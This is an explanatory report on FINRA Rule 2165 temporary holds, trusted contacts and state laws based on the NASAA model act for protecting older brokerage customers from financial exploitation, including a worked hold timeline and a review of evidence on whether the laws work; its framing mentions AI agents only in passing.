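# Temporary transaction holds and trusted contacts at brokerage firms, and what they offer as a model for pausing AI agents

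## Why a brokerage firm might delay a customer's own order

When a US brokerage firm places a temporary hold, it refuses for a limited time to carry out a particular withdrawal or trade while it investigates whether someone is financially exploiting the customer. Since 2018, rules of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, have protected firms that place such holds on the accounts of older or impaired customers. Under the same package of rules, firms must ask individual customers for a trusted contact, someone the firm may call about the account but who has no authority over it. States have passed parallel laws. Together, these measures are a well-developed response to the general problem of handling an instruction that is valid on its face but may still do harm. The same problem now arises with AI agents, software built on AI models that carries out trades and payments on a user's behalf.

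Suppose a 78-year-old customer calls her brokerage firm and orders a $200,000 wire to a bank account she has never paid before. She passes the identity checks and wants the money sent today, but when the employee asks what it is for, her answer sounds rehearsed. If a scammer is behind the order and the firm sends the money, the firm usually can't recover it. But refusing a legitimate order would keep a competent adult from her own property, perhaps on the day she closes on a house, and may breach the firm's duty to follow her instructions.

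The FBI runs a team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds before the thief can move them on. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the team did this in 642 incidents involving victims aged 60 or over in 2025, and banks froze about $32.9 million of the $65.4 million at stake. People in that age group reported $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI that year, so the frozen money came to less than half of one percent of the total. Banks can also recall wires without the FBI, so the true recovery rate may be somewhat higher. Still, the gap between those two shares suggests that recovery depends on catching the money while it sits in the first receiving account, and that few victims manage it. *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, says "the money is gone" once scammers impersonating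 FTC staff have access to it.

Before 2018, FINRA's rules gave a firm little protection if it refused to pay. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11*, which announced the hold rule, names three existing rules that a refusal could breach: Rule 2010, which sets general standards of commercial honor; Rule 2150, which forbids improper use of a customer's securities or funds; and Rule 11870, which governs account transfers between firms. On a plain reading of these rules, a firm that delayed a wire out of concern for the customer was withholding someone else's property. Federal privacy rules also limit what a firm may tell outsiders about a customer, which made it difficult to call the customer's daughter. The firm could question the customer and try to talk her out of the wire, which FINRA still encourages as a first step in most cases. If she insisted, the firm had to either pay or risk breaching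 the rules.

The hold rule, Rule 2165, changed this by creating a safe harbor, a provision that protects a firm from violating specified rules if it follows a set procedure. The rule permits holds but does not require them, so a firm that suspects exploitation and pays anyway does not violate Rule 2165. The protection covers only the three FINRA rules just named. State law largely determines whether the customer can sue the firm over a hold.

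### Who is involved

The firm in the example is a broker-dealer, a company that buys and sells securities for customers and for its own account. The employee on the phone is probably a registered representative, the licensed person who handles the customer's account. A representative who has spoken with a customer for years is well placed to notice when she sounds unlike herself, and FINRA observes in a notice that the representative may be the first person to detect a problem. In the same notice, FINRA says the firm need not discuss its suspicions with the representative if it suspects the representative of exploiting the customer.

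The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body whose rules bind its member firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve its rules before they take effect. Each state also has its own securities regulator. These regulators belong to the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which drafts model laws that state legislatures may enact in whole or in part.

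These bodies supervise firms. Adult Protective Services (APS), the state or county agencies that investigate abuse and exploitation of older and vulnerable adults, are mainly responsible for finding out whether a particular son is stealing from his mother, though the police sometimes do this too. The firm controls the mother's money but knows her mostly through phone calls and account records. An APS caseworker can visit her at home and talk to her neighbors, but does not control the account and may hear of the case only after the firm reports it.

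### What the firm can stop, and on what evidence

Brokerage rules distinguish between two kinds of order. A disbursement moves money or securities out of the account, such as by wire or by transfer to another firm. A transaction buys or sells securities inside the account. If a customer sells $200,000 of stock on Monday and wires out the proceeds on Wednesday, the sale is a transaction and the wire is a disbursement.

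Rule 2165 originally covered only disbursements, but it now covers transactions too. FINRA explained that the original rule did not apply to a customer's order to sell shares but could apply to a request to pay out the proceeds. Holding the payout would keep the cash from a scammer, but the sale might already have left the customer with a tax bill and without an investment she had meant to keep. Some frauds also need no disbursement. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, from January 2026, mentions "ramp and dump" schemes, in which fraudsters drive up the price of a stock they own and then sell it to people they have persuaded to buy, so the victim's money leaves through an ordinary purchase.

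To use the safe harbor, the firm must reasonably believe that someone has exploited, is exploiting or will try to exploit the customer. The belief must rest on facts, but the firm doesn't need proof. In the example, the unfamiliar payee, the hurry and the rehearsed answer might together be enough. The customer must also be a "specified adult": a person aged 65 or older, or a younger adult whom the firm reasonably believes to have a mental or physical impairment that leaves them unable to protect themselves.

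The rule covers the 78-year-old customer because of her age, but her age is poor evidence that her order is the result of fraud. *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026) reports the FTC's finding that, after adjustment for population, people aged 60 and over were 14 percent less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud. The case for treating older customers differently is that they tend to lose more when they are defrauded and, as FINRA points out, people living on a lifetime's savings have little chance to earn the money back.

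### Three routes by which the money leaves

FINRA's broad definition of financial exploitation includes wrongfully taking a specified adult's money or securities, and gaining control of them through deception, intimidation or undue influence, whether or not the person doing so has legal authority over the customer's affairs. The definition covers three quite different situations, which leave different evidence at the firm.

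A customer may place an order because a stranger has deceived them. In a typical impostor scam, as Almazora describes it, a caller claims that the victim's account is compromised and tells the victim to "protect" the savings by moving them. Some callers also coach victims on what to tell bank employees, so the customer may have prepared answers to the firm's questions. The customer may also believe the scammer. In 2025 an FBI program called Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people whom agents had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 percent of them did not know they were being scammed. The program looks for people who are still in the middle of a scam, so that share is probably higher than it would be among all victims, but these are also the people who would be asking a brokerage firm to wire money. FTC staff who call the victims of FTC impersonators similarly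 find it hard to convince them that the staff are from the real FTC and that the earlier callers were frauds.

A relative, such as a son, may instead pressure the customer. She knows who will receive the money, but she may be afraid of her son, or depend on him for meals and lifts to the doctor, and she agrees because refusing seems worse to her than losing the money. Lawyers call this undue influence when the pressure is strong enough to replace the person's own judgment. The firm will find this very hard to distinguish from generosity, since parents and grandparents often pay for house deposits and tuition. If the son is standing next to her when the firm calls back, she will probably confirm the order.

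The order may also come from someone else with the legal right to give it. A power of attorney is a document that authorizes one person, called the agent or attorney-in-fact, to act for another. Older people often sign one so that a child can pay the bills if they fall ill. When the agent orders a wire, the firm checks the document and finds that the agent is authorized to give the instruction. The order may still be improper if its purpose is to move the money into the agent's own account. The customer may not know about the order, so calling her can reveal more than it would in a case of deception or pressure, provided she is well enough to answer.

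In all of these cases the firm receives an instruction that is valid in the narrow sense that the customer or her lawful agent really gave it. In an account takeover, by contrast, a thief gets into the account and gives orders in the customer's name. Stronger passwords and identity checks are a sensible defense against takeover, but they do nothing against an order the customer or her agent really gave. Across all ages, people reported about $360 million in losses from account takeover to the FBI in 2025, against $8.6 billion from investment fraud, where victims generally send the money themselves. To prevent the larger loss, a firm has to ask why an order was given as well as who gave it, and asking a customer why she is moving her own savings is far more intrusive than checking her identity.

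### The scale of the losses

People aged 60 and over reported $7.748 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 59 percent more than the year before, in 201,266 complaints. The same age group reported about $3 billion to the FTC, up from about $600 million in 2020 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). A victim can file with both agencies, so the two totals should not be added. Adjusting for unreported fraud, the FTC estimates that older adults lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. Losses above $100,000 made up 6 percent of older adults' loss reports to the FTC but 70 percent of the dollars reported, according to Almazora. People keep sums of that size in brokerage and retirement accounts.

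The FTC explained how it arrives at such a wide range in the previous year's report, where the estimate for 2024 ran from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. For the upper figure, the FTC assumed that only 2 percent of losses under $1,000, and 6.7 percent of larger ones, are reported to its database. Those rates come from a study that matched customer records in nine FTC cases against complaints about the same companies, and none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. For the lower figure, the FTC assumed that every loss of $10,000 or more is reported. Losses of that size made up 93 percent of all reported dollars in 2024, so nearly the whole range depends on how often people report them. The upper estimate in effect multiplies each of these losses by about fifteen, using a reporting rate that nobody has measured for losses that big, so it is best read as a ceiling. FINRA nonetheless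 cites the $81.5 billion figure in its latest rule filing, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026).

The totals also exclude most theft by a relative, or by an agent under a power of attorney, although Rule 2165 covers such theft just as fully as other scams and fraud. The FBI's complaint center collects reports of crime committed over the internet, and the FTC's largest categories are investment, impostor and romance scams.

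### Chronology

- **2016:** NASAA adopts its model act on the financial exploitation of vulnerable adults.
- **February 2017:** The SEC approves FINRA Rule 2165, on temporary holds, and the trusted contact amendments to Rule 4512.
- **February 5, 2018:** Both take effect.
- **March 2022:** Amendments extend Rule 2165 from disbursements to transactions and allow longer holds.
- **August 2026:** FINRA asks the SEC to approve still longer holds under Rule 2165, and a new Rule 2166 that would permit a shorter temporary delay for suspected fraud against any adult customer.

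## FINRA Rule 2165: how a temporary hold works

The current version of Rule 2165 took effect on March 17, 2022. FINRA has since asked the SEC to allow longer holds, but that request was still pending in October 2026, according to FINRA's quarterly agenda. The rule's text, FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, is about two pages long and doesn't define some of its most important terms, so firms also have to read what FINRA and the SEC wrote when they adopted and amended the rule.

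### Whom and what the rule covers

A customer aged 65 or older is a specified adult regardless of their ability to look after themselves. For a younger adult, the firm may base its belief in an impairment on what its employees have seen in dealing with the customer, such as three calls in one morning with the same question, or on outside evidence, such as a court's finding of incapacity. FINRA says the firm may not ignore evidence to the contrary.

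An impairment can bring a younger customer under the rule, but it never justifies a hold by itself. The firm must also believe that somebody is exploiting the customer. Wells Fargo asked FINRA to allow holds for impaired customers even without a suspected exploiter. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2022) records that FINRA refused, saying that firms are badly placed to diagnose cognitive decline and that such a power would intrude too far on customers' choices. The rule therefore doesn't allow a hold when a 70-year-old with early dementia decides to put her savings into a single speculative stock, unless the firm believes that someone talked her into it for their own gain.

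Financial exploitation includes taking the adult's money, gaining control of it by deception or pressure, and converting the adult's property, which in law means treating someone else's property as one's own. The definition covers omissions as well as acts, so it can apply to a guardian (someone a court appoints to manage another person's affairs) who stops paying the nursing home and keeps the money.

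The definition also includes acts done "through the use of a power of attorney, guardianship, or any other authority." So even if a nephew's power of attorney entitles him to order a wire, the firm can still ask whether he is using it to enrich himself.

### Reasonable belief, and who may act on it

The rule does not define reasonable belief. The belief may concern exploitation that someone has only attempted or is about to attempt, so a firm can act before any money is lost. FINRA's simplest example is a payment that fits a well-known scam, such as a "fee" to release lottery winnings.

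Twenty-one commenters wrote to the SEC about FINRA's 2016 proposal, and only the securities law clinic at Cornell Law School opposed holds outright. The clinic called the standard "too low relative to the potential harm" to a customer who can't withdraw her money, and predicted that firms would place holds by default whenever they were worried about an older customer. FINRA replied that firms needed a defined way to respond to suspected exploitation, and that its existing rules might otherwise discourage them from acting. The SEC accepted this in *Notice of Filing of Partial Amendment No. 1* (2017), its order approving the original rule.

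In its reply, FINRA explains why firms needed a safe harbor, but not why the threshold should be this low. A better defense is that the firm has to decide within hours, before it has investigated anything. If it needed something close to proof, it could rarely place a hold in time to find out whether its suspicion was right. The low threshold leads to some mistaken holds, and most of the rule's other conditions are meant to limit their number or length.

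One such condition is that only someone in a supervisory, compliance or legal role may place, extend or end a hold, so the representative who handles the account can't place one alone. The firm's written procedures must list the titles of the people authorized to make these decisions. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, asked FINRA to let firms authorize other trained reviewers as well. FINRA declined because it regards a hold as a serious step that can damage the firm's relationship with the customer.

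Many smaller brokerage firms deal with customers but leave custody of the customers' assets to a larger "clearing" firm. In that case, the smaller firm can decide to place a hold and instruct the clearing firm to carry it out.

A firm that relies on the rule must also have written procedures for identifying and escalating suspected exploitation, and must train its staff. The safe harbor covers only holds that meet the rule's requirements, so a firm that places a hold without these procedures and training may not be protected, even if its suspicion is correct.

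### A $60,000 wire on the calendar

FINRA lists four holds that saved older investors from losses: $200,000 in a scam involving a supposed CIA lawsuit, $60,000 in a romance scam, $10,000 in a lottery scam, and $50,000 that a brother-in-law was trying to take. A firm can sometimes resolve a scam case quickly by showing the customer that the request fits a known pattern. Cases involving relatives or caregivers tend to take longer, so the invented case below involves a relative.

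Walter is 74 and has $400,000 in a brokerage account. His nephew Dean holds his power of attorney, and his daughter Anna is his trusted contact. One Monday, Dean orders a $60,000 wire to a company the firm has never paid. The representative looks up the company and finds that Dean owns it. She calls Walter, who knows nothing about a wire. She takes the matter to a compliance officer, who places a hold that afternoon.

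That Monday is Day 0. The rule counts in business days, so the calendar times below would be slightly longer if a holiday intervened.

| Day | Calendar time | What happens | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday | The hold and the internal review begin | A reasonable belief that someone is exploiting Walter |
| 2 | Wednesday | Deadline for notice | Notice to everyone authorized on the account and to the trusted contact, with exceptions |
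| 15 | 3 weeks | First limit | No further condition |
| 25 | 5 weeks | Second limit | An internal review that supports the belief |
| 55 | 11 weeks | Third limit | The same support, plus a report to a state authority or court |

The firm must start its internal review immediately, but the rule does not prescribe the steps, which FINRA says depend on the facts. A trade group for independent firms pointed out that a firm has good records of a customer's usual trading and withdrawals, but could harm a criminal investigation by interviewing witnesses. In Walter's case, the compliance officer might go through Dean's orders over the past year and ask him what the company does, while the $60,000 stays in Walter's account.

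By the end of Day 2 the firm must give notice of the hold and the reason for it, by phone, letter or email. FINRA counts a mailed letter or a voicemail as notice, so the firm can meet the deadline before Walter has heard about the hold. Some commenters wanted more than two days, but FINRA kept the deadline because it considers these cases urgent and wanted to match the NASAA model act.

Dean is authorized on the account, so he would ordinarily receive notice too. FINRA's first draft would have required the firm to notify him even if it suspected him of exploitation, because the exception for suspects covered trusted contacts but not authorized persons. SIFMA and the brokerage firm LPL objected that telling a suspected exploiter could put the customer at greater risk. Dean might drop this wire and empty Walter's bank account instead, or pressure Walter into saying he had approved the wire.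 FINRA then extended the exception to authorized persons.

Under the rule's text, the firm doesn't have to notify Dean if it "reasonably believes" he is exploiting Walter. FINRA's FAQ also lets the firm wait if it reasonably suspects that Dean may be involved and needs time to investigate. If the review clears him, the firm should notify him then. This lower standard seems right, since late notice would do little harm to an innocent nephew, while early notice could be very useful to a guilty one. The firm must still notify Walter, unless he is unavailable.

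On Day 6, Walter's monthly mortgage payment falls due, and the firm has to let it through. The hold applies only to the suspicious wire, and the firm has no reason to think the mortgage payment benefits Dean. Blocking the payment could leave Walter with late fees and, if the block lasted long enough, put his house at risk. FINRA tells firms to assess each disbursement separately. Even if Dean had asked to transfer the whole account to another firm, and the hold therefore covered every asset in it, the firm would still have to pay Walter's regular bills.

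Some firms prefer to restrict the entire account for operational reasons. FINRA allows this if the firm has procedures reasonably designed to let legitimate payments and trades go ahead. A firm that blocks a payment it does not reasonably suspect can't rely on the safe harbor.

#### From Day 15 to Day 55

The compliance officer could place the hold on Day 0 because of an unfamiliar payee and one phone call, but it expires on Day 15 unless the findings of the firm's internal review point to exploitation. If they do, the firm can extend the hold by 10 business days. NASAA wanted firms to get a regulator's approval before extending a hold past 15 business days, but FINRA left the decision with the firm. FINRA's rule therefore lets the firm hold Walter's money for five weeks before it tells any public authority, although some states require an earlier report.

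To extend a hold beyond Day 25, the firm must have reported its belief to a state regulator, a state agency or a court. FINRA reads this to include state and local Adult Protective Services (APS) and police. The agency does not have to agree with the report or reply to it. The SEC considered this condition reasonable because a hold that long is a serious step for both the firm and the customer. FINRA chose not to require a report of every hold because firms resolve some cases quickly, and reporting those would take up agencies' time.

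The 2022 amendments added the 30 extra business days. FINRA justified them largely with a figure from the national association of APS programs, whose members' investigations lasted 52.6 days on average. The SEC described a 55-business-day maximum as more in line with that average. If the 52.6 days are calendar days, the new limit of 77 calendar days exceeds the average by more than three weeks, while the old limit of 25 business days, or 35 calendar days, fell well short of it. The average covers all reported maltreatment, though, and the association says financial cases often take longer.

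APS, a regulator, the police or a court can end or extend the hold at any point. An agency can request an extension without a formal order. The firm must keep a record of the request but need not report it to FINRA. The rule sets no maximum for a hold that an authority extends, so the 55-day limit applies only when the firm acts on its own.

The firm can also end the hold early. Suppose that on Day 9 Anna finds a loan agreement that Walter had signed and forgotten, and he confirms it to the firm in private. The firm would probably no longer reasonably believe that Walter was being exploited, and FINRA would expect it to release the wire. A trade association for investment funds asked FINRA to write that duty into the rule, but FINRA declined, so the duty appears only in its response to comments.

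Walter can't end the hold himself. If he calls on Day 4 to ask the firm to send the money, the firm should weigh his objection against the other evidence, but it does not have to comply. The Cornell clinic argued in 2021 that this "unduly limits the customers autonomy," and proposed a right to override the hold in limited circumstances, since some customers understand the risk and want to go ahead anyway. FINRA answered that an override would "give a powerful tool to the person exploiting the customer," and the SEC agreed.

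FINRA's argument is convincing in Walter's case, because Dean could be standing beside him during the call. It would be less convincing if Walter had to confirm the override in person, away from Dean. The present rule allows neither kind of override, so a customer who really does want to give $60,000 to a nephew can only try to persuade the firm, a state authority or a court to end the hold, which can last up to eleven weeks.

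#### When the hold expires

If nobody has resolved the case by Day 55, the firm loses its protection under the rule. If it still refuses to pay, it again risks breaching the three FINRA rules that the safe harbor covers. The rule doesn't order the firm to send the wire or permit it to cancel Dean's instruction. A group representing annuity insurers complained that this leaves firms in the "unenviable position" of deciding whether to pay before the investigation is over.

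FINRA has acknowledged that a firm may sometimes have to keep a hold in place after the safe-harbor period if circumstances beyond its control prevent it from resolving the matter. It would be safer for Walter's firm to get APS to request more time before Day 55, but APS might not do so. Edward Jones, a large brokerage firm, told FINRA that some APS agencies lack the resources to review cases quickly, yet hesitate to request an extension until they know whether exploitation has occurred. FINRA has proposed a ceiling of 145 business days for cases in which the authority has not responded to the firm's follow-up, according to InvestmentNews.

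### The records the firm keeps

If FINRA asks, the firm must be able to produce its file on the hold. In Walter's case that file would contain:

- Dean's order and the resulting hold
- the finding that led the firm to suspect exploitation
- the name and title of the compliance officer who authorized the hold
- the notices to Walter and Anna
- the internal review
- the reasons for each extension, including any communications with APS or another authority

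The requirement that firms justify each extension in writing dates from 2022. The Cornell clinic had doubts about holds but supported this requirement because it makes firms less likely to impose unnecessary extensions.

The list applies only when the firm places a hold. Rule 2165 does not appear to require a record if the compliance officer reviews an order like Dean's and decides to pay it. Examiners can therefore use these files to look for unjustified holds, but the files are much less useful for finding exploitation that a firm noticed and let through.

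### Why holding the payout was not enough

Before 2022, FINRA's safe harbor covered only disbursements. Suppose Walter's account had held no cash, and Dean had first sold $60,000 of stock to pay for the wire. The safe harbor would have protected the firm for holding the wire, but not for refusing the sale. If Walter had bought the stock years ago for $20,000, the sale would have produced a taxable gain of $40,000. At a federal tax rate of 15 percent, he would owe $6,000, even though Dean never received the money.

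An annuity is a contract with an insurance company, and cashing it out early can be worse because the insurer often takes a surrender charge. A 6 percent charge on $60,000 would cost Walter $3,600, possibly on top of tax. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2021) lists other examples that firms and investor advocates gave FINRA. A customer may sell out of a fund that has closed to new investors and be unable to buy back in. An exploiter who controls the account may also put the proceeds into risky investments without withdrawing anything.

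The 2022 amendments also let firms hold the sale or purchase itself, under the same conditions and time limits. NASAA argued that firms should hold a transaction only when holding the disbursement alone would not protect the customer, and that they should explain each transaction hold in writing. FINRA rejected this because firms would have to compare the consequences of stepping in at different stages, which would complicate an urgent decision.

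NASAA had a point about sales. A mistaken hold on a payout delays the customer's money, while a mistaken hold on a sale also exposes her to price changes in the meantime. If a $60,000 holding fell by 20 percent during a three-week hold, she would lose $12,000, and Rule 2165 does not require the firm to compensate her. FINRA recognizes in its economic analysis that the cost of such a mistaken hold depends mainly on how far the price moves. Purchases are different, because when a fraudster persuades a customer to buy a worthless stock, the purchase itself causes the loss, and a hold on later withdrawals would not prevent it.

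### What the safe harbor leaves open

A firm could also misuse holds to keep customers. When a representative moves to a rival firm, many of her clients may ask to move their accounts with her. FINRA treats an account transfer as a disbursement, so her old firm could claim to suspect exploitation and delay the transfers of every client over 65 while it tried to change their minds.

The safe harbor does not protect such holds, because the firm has no reasonable belief that anyone is exploiting the clients. They may also violate Rule 2140, which forbids firms from interfering with customers' account transfers in employment disputes. FINRA has said it would discipline a firm for using Rule 2165 for inappropriate purposes and would closely examine any firm with an unusually large number of holds for its size and business.

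By June 2021, neither FINRA nor any state had disciplined a firm for misusing a hold, and FINRA had found no reported customer complaints about holds under the rule. This is only mildly reassuring, because firms file those complaint reports themselves and only 31 of the firms that answered FINRA's 2020 survey had ever placed a hold.

Several investor advocates wanted FINRA to require a hold whenever a firm reasonably believes that exploitation is taking place. St. John's University's securities arbitration clinic argued that small and midsized firms were avoiding holds for fear of lawsuits, and suggested that FINRA consider making holds mandatory. FINRA kept them optional, saying that discretion allows firms to use them judiciously. A mandatory rule would probably catch more exploitation, but it would also give firms a reason to place holds in doubtful cases to protect themselves, and more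 holds would be false alarms.

The firm is still responsible for how it uses its discretion, and the safe harbor covers only a decision to place a hold. The safe harbor also protects the firm's employees, but it doesn't stop customers from complaining about them. If Walter complained about his representative, the complaint might have to go on her registration record even if the firm had followed the rule exactly, though she could add an explanation.

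Rule 2165 also does not stop a customer from suing. Firms asked FINRA to protect them from private claims over their decisions to hold or to pay, and FINRA replied that the rule offers relief only from FINRA's own rules. It said firms already faced the risk of litigation whenever they made or withheld a payment, and some states separately grant them immunity.

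## State laws based on the NASAA model act

A firm that wants protection from customers' lawsuits must rely on state law. Most states have enacted at least part of a model act that NASAA (2016) adopted in January 2016, a year before the SEC approved Rule 2165. These laws generally also cover investment advisers (firms that manage clients' money or give advice for a fee), which FINRA does not supervise.

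### What the model act requires and allows

If Walter's state had enacted the act unchanged, his representative would have to notify both APS and the state securities regulator promptly once she learned that Dean owns the company and that Walter knows nothing about the wire. The duty would fall on her personally, and on any supervisor, compliance officer or lawyer at the firm who came to the same belief. Some commenters wanted to limit the duty to senior staff, who have more experience with such decisions. In its commentary, NASAA (2025) says it included representatives because they are often closer to the customer.

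The representative must report if she reasonably believes that exploitation "may have occurred." This means she must report if she believes Dean may be stealing from Walter and a reasonable person could believe the same. Industry trade groups asked NASAA to make reporting voluntary, while consumer advocates and APS professionals wanted it to be mandatory. NASAA made it mandatory because so much elder abuse goes unreported, citing an estimate from the national APS association that only one in 44 cases of financial abuse is reported. But firms probably never learn of many of the unreported cases, and requiring firms to report can't bring those to light.

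The representative may also call Anna, because Walter named her in advance. The act makes this call optional, but Rule 2165 requires the firm to notify the trusted contact of a hold unless it suspects her too. The act doesn't require firms to ask customers for a trusted contact. Some firms told NASAA they would like to be able to call anyone "reasonably associated" with the account, and some states allow this.

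The firm may delay the $60,000 wire once it has begun an internal review and reasonably believes that sending it may result in exploitation. Within two business days, it must notify both agencies and write to everyone authorized on the account, except anyone it suspects of the exploitation. Within seven business days, it must report the results of its review to the agencies. APS would hear about Dean's order by Wednesday and receive the firm's findings by the following Wednesday.

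The act also requires the firm to give APS and the police any relevant records they request. NASAA understood that APS agencies often struggled to get records from financial firms quickly. A caseworker who had a year of Dean's orders could ask Walter about each one.

### How the act differs from Rule 2165

| | Model act | Rule 2165 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Staff must promptly report to APS and the securities regulator | None, but the firm must report before it can hold past Day 25 |
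| Who can extend a delay | APS or the securities regulator, and then a court | The firm itself, a state authority or a court |
| Maximum length | 25 business days without a court order | 55 business days on the firm's own decision |
| Protection from civil suits | Immunity for reports, calls to named contacts and delays | None |

FINRA set its time limit with the length of APS investigations in mind, whereas NASAA meant the delay to last only long enough to stop the payment, alert APS and reach the customer. Consumer advocates had warned that a long delay could lead to bounced checks and missed bills, so NASAA declined to go beyond 25 business days. When NASAA reviewed the act in 2020 and 2021, state regulators disagreed about whether to allow more time. Firms wanted longer delays and complained that agencies often told them nothing after they made a report.

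A brokerage firm has to keep track of both limits because the act grants immunity only for a delay that complies with it. If Walter's firm were still holding the wire on Day 30 without a court order, FINRA's safe harbor could apply, but the act's immunity would not.

The immunity applies only if the firm acted in good faith and with reasonable care, and NASAA intends courts to judge both objectively, at least for reports. Walter could therefore still sue and argue that the firm was careless, for instance because it never asked him about the loan agreement. The act does not protect a decision to pay, so if the firm sends the wire and Dean turns out to be a thief, Walter can sue as before. A cautious compliance officer who cares mainly about lawsuits would therefore prefer to hold in doubtful cases, much as under a mandatory rule.

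### How states adopted and changed it

Alabama, Indiana, Louisiana and Vermont were the first to adopt laws based on the model act, in 2016. By NASAA's list, the number of adopting states reached 14 in 2017, 25 in 2019 and 35 in 2021. Connecticut, Georgia and Wyoming followed in 2023, Kansas in 2024 and Idaho in 2025, bringing the total to 40. NASAA's September 2025 commentary still gives the total as 35, probably because nobody updated the figure after 2021. Washington, Missouri and Nevada had enacted similar laws before the model act existed, so 43 states now have some version of these protections. The seven states missing from NASAA's list include New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois.

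Many of these states enacted only parts of the act or changed its terms. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) lists the date each law took effect and the firms it covered. The table combines these dates with NASAA's account of reporting duties and its August 2022 list of states that allow holds on transactions.

| State | In effect | Firms covered | Holds on transactions | Reports to state agencies |
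|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2017 | All financial institutions | Yes | Mandatory |
| Maine | September 2019 | Broker-dealers and investment advisers | No | Mandatory |
| Arkansas | August 2017 | Broker-dealers and investment advisers | Yes | Voluntary |
| Tennessee | May 2017 | Broker-dealers and investment advisers | No | Voluntary |

Maine's law is nearly identical to the model act. Tennessee kept the power to delay a payment but dropped the duty to report, so a firm can place a hold without telling APS, much as it can under Rule 2165 for the first five weeks. Laws outside a state's securities code may also require reports. Mississippi's version of the act protects voluntary reports, but the state already had a separate law requiring financial institutions to report suspected elder exploitation.

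Washington's law, from 2010, is the oldest and covers all financial institutions. Missouri's 2015 law covered only broker-dealers until 2020, when the state extended it to investment advisers and to transactions. Missouri also began requiring a review every 30 days after a firm extends a hold. This is an alternative to a fixed maximum. It allows time for a slow investigation but makes someone reconsider the hold regularly. Some states go further and require firms to place holds in certain cases, according to an FTC chart current to October 2024.

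#### Holds on purchases and sales

NASAA left transaction holds out of the model act because it preferred to hold the proceeds in escrow, and because delaying a trade might conflict with federal securities rules. But 21 states allowed transaction holds by August 2022. States that allow only disbursement holds told NASAA that they wanted to respect customers' autonomy, and that a sale inside the account doesn't change who owns the money. The other points of disagreement were price changes and tax, as with Rule 2165.

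States that allow transaction holds said that firms rarely use them and that investigators confirmed exploitation in every case reported. This suggests that firms reserve them for strong cases, although the review does not give the number of cases. In other states, some firms' customer contracts give them the right to hold trades. Such a clause may help a firm defend a lawsuit, but a hold outside the statute doesn't get the statute's immunity.

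#### Banks

Most of these laws do not cover banks. If a scammer's victim first moves $60,000 from her brokerage account to her own checking account, the brokerage firm may see nothing unusual, and the bank then has to decide whether to wire the money to the scammer. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Foundation releases report on state hold laws* (2025), roughly half of states let banks hold suspicious transactions. Florida's 2020 law covered broker-dealers and investment advisers, and a second law, in effect since January 2025, lets other financial institutions delay payments too. A summary by the Florida Legislature (2024) states that these institutions must train their employees before delaying any payment.

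### Whether the laws reduce exploitation

In its review, NASAA called the laws "overwhelmingly successful," and no state regulator reported systematic misuse of holds. The review relied mainly on surveys and conversations with regulators, firms and others who work with the laws, and it didn't compare states that had the laws with states that didn't.

Carlin and colleagues made that comparison. Thirty states had such laws by the end of 2020, and the laws took effect at different times. The economists' main measure was the monthly number of suspicious activity reports about elder financial exploitation in each of 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020. Banks, brokerage firms and many other financial companies must file a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury when a suspicious transaction involves at least $5,000, and the form has a category for such exploitation.

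The economists compared the change in reports in adopting states with the change elsewhere over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. Reports were rising across the country, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the laws look harmful. For example, reports in one county might rise from 1.0 to 1.4 a month after its state adopts the law, while reports in a similar county without the law rise from 1.0 to 1.6. The estimated effect of the law would then be a reduction of 0.2 reports a month.

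This comparison works only if reports in both groups would have followed the same trend without the laws. Nobody can test that assumption directly, but the evidence for it is fairly good. Reports in the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, and neither a state's earlier rate of reported exploitation nor its residents' ages or incomes predicted when it would adopt a law.

The laws reduced reports by an estimated 0.186 per county per month, or 14 percent of the average of 1.3. The standard error is 0.092, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than 1 percent of the average to about 28 percent. The laws may have had a substantial effect or almost none. The estimated reduction grew from 9 percent of the average in the first year to 23 percent in the second, possibly because firms needed time to train staff and collect trusted contacts.

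About 80 percent of the monthly county figures were zero, so the economists also ran a Poisson model, which is suited to such counts. It showed a reduction of about 14 percent late in the second year, but this was not statistically significant. The evidence was stronger for reports involving fund transfers, which a hold is most likely to stop.

The estimate has changed between versions of the paper. The first version of *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) reported 4 to 6 percent fewer suspected cases and a 4.5 percent drop in personal bankruptcies. The version published in 2023 reports a 15 percent reduction, according to Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*. Later versions had more months of data, which may explain part of the change. No independent study appears to have confirmed or disputed the result.

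#### Fewer reports and less exploitation

Firms must report attempted thefts to the Treasury as well as completed ones. If Walter's firm stops Dean's suspicious $60,000 wire, it must still report the attempt. Holds could therefore save customers millions of dollars without changing the number of reports. This means the study can't show how much money holds saved, and something other than those savings must explain the drop in reports.

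The laws might have deterred relatives who learned that the firm could call someone else in the family, or firms might have intervened before the sums reached $5,000. In either case, actual exploitation would have fallen. But firms might have filed fewer reports about the same amount of exploitation, for example because a call to the customer's daughter persuaded them, correctly or not, that nothing was wrong.

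Reports to state regulators, by contrast, were increasing in states with laws based on the model act, according to NASAA's *State Report and Hold Laws Show Positive Impact* (2020). This is consistent with the study, since a new duty to report to the state would produce more state reports even if exploitation were falling. It also shows how strongly these counts depend on reporting rules. A firm that has just written to two state agencies might also feel less need to file a federal report.

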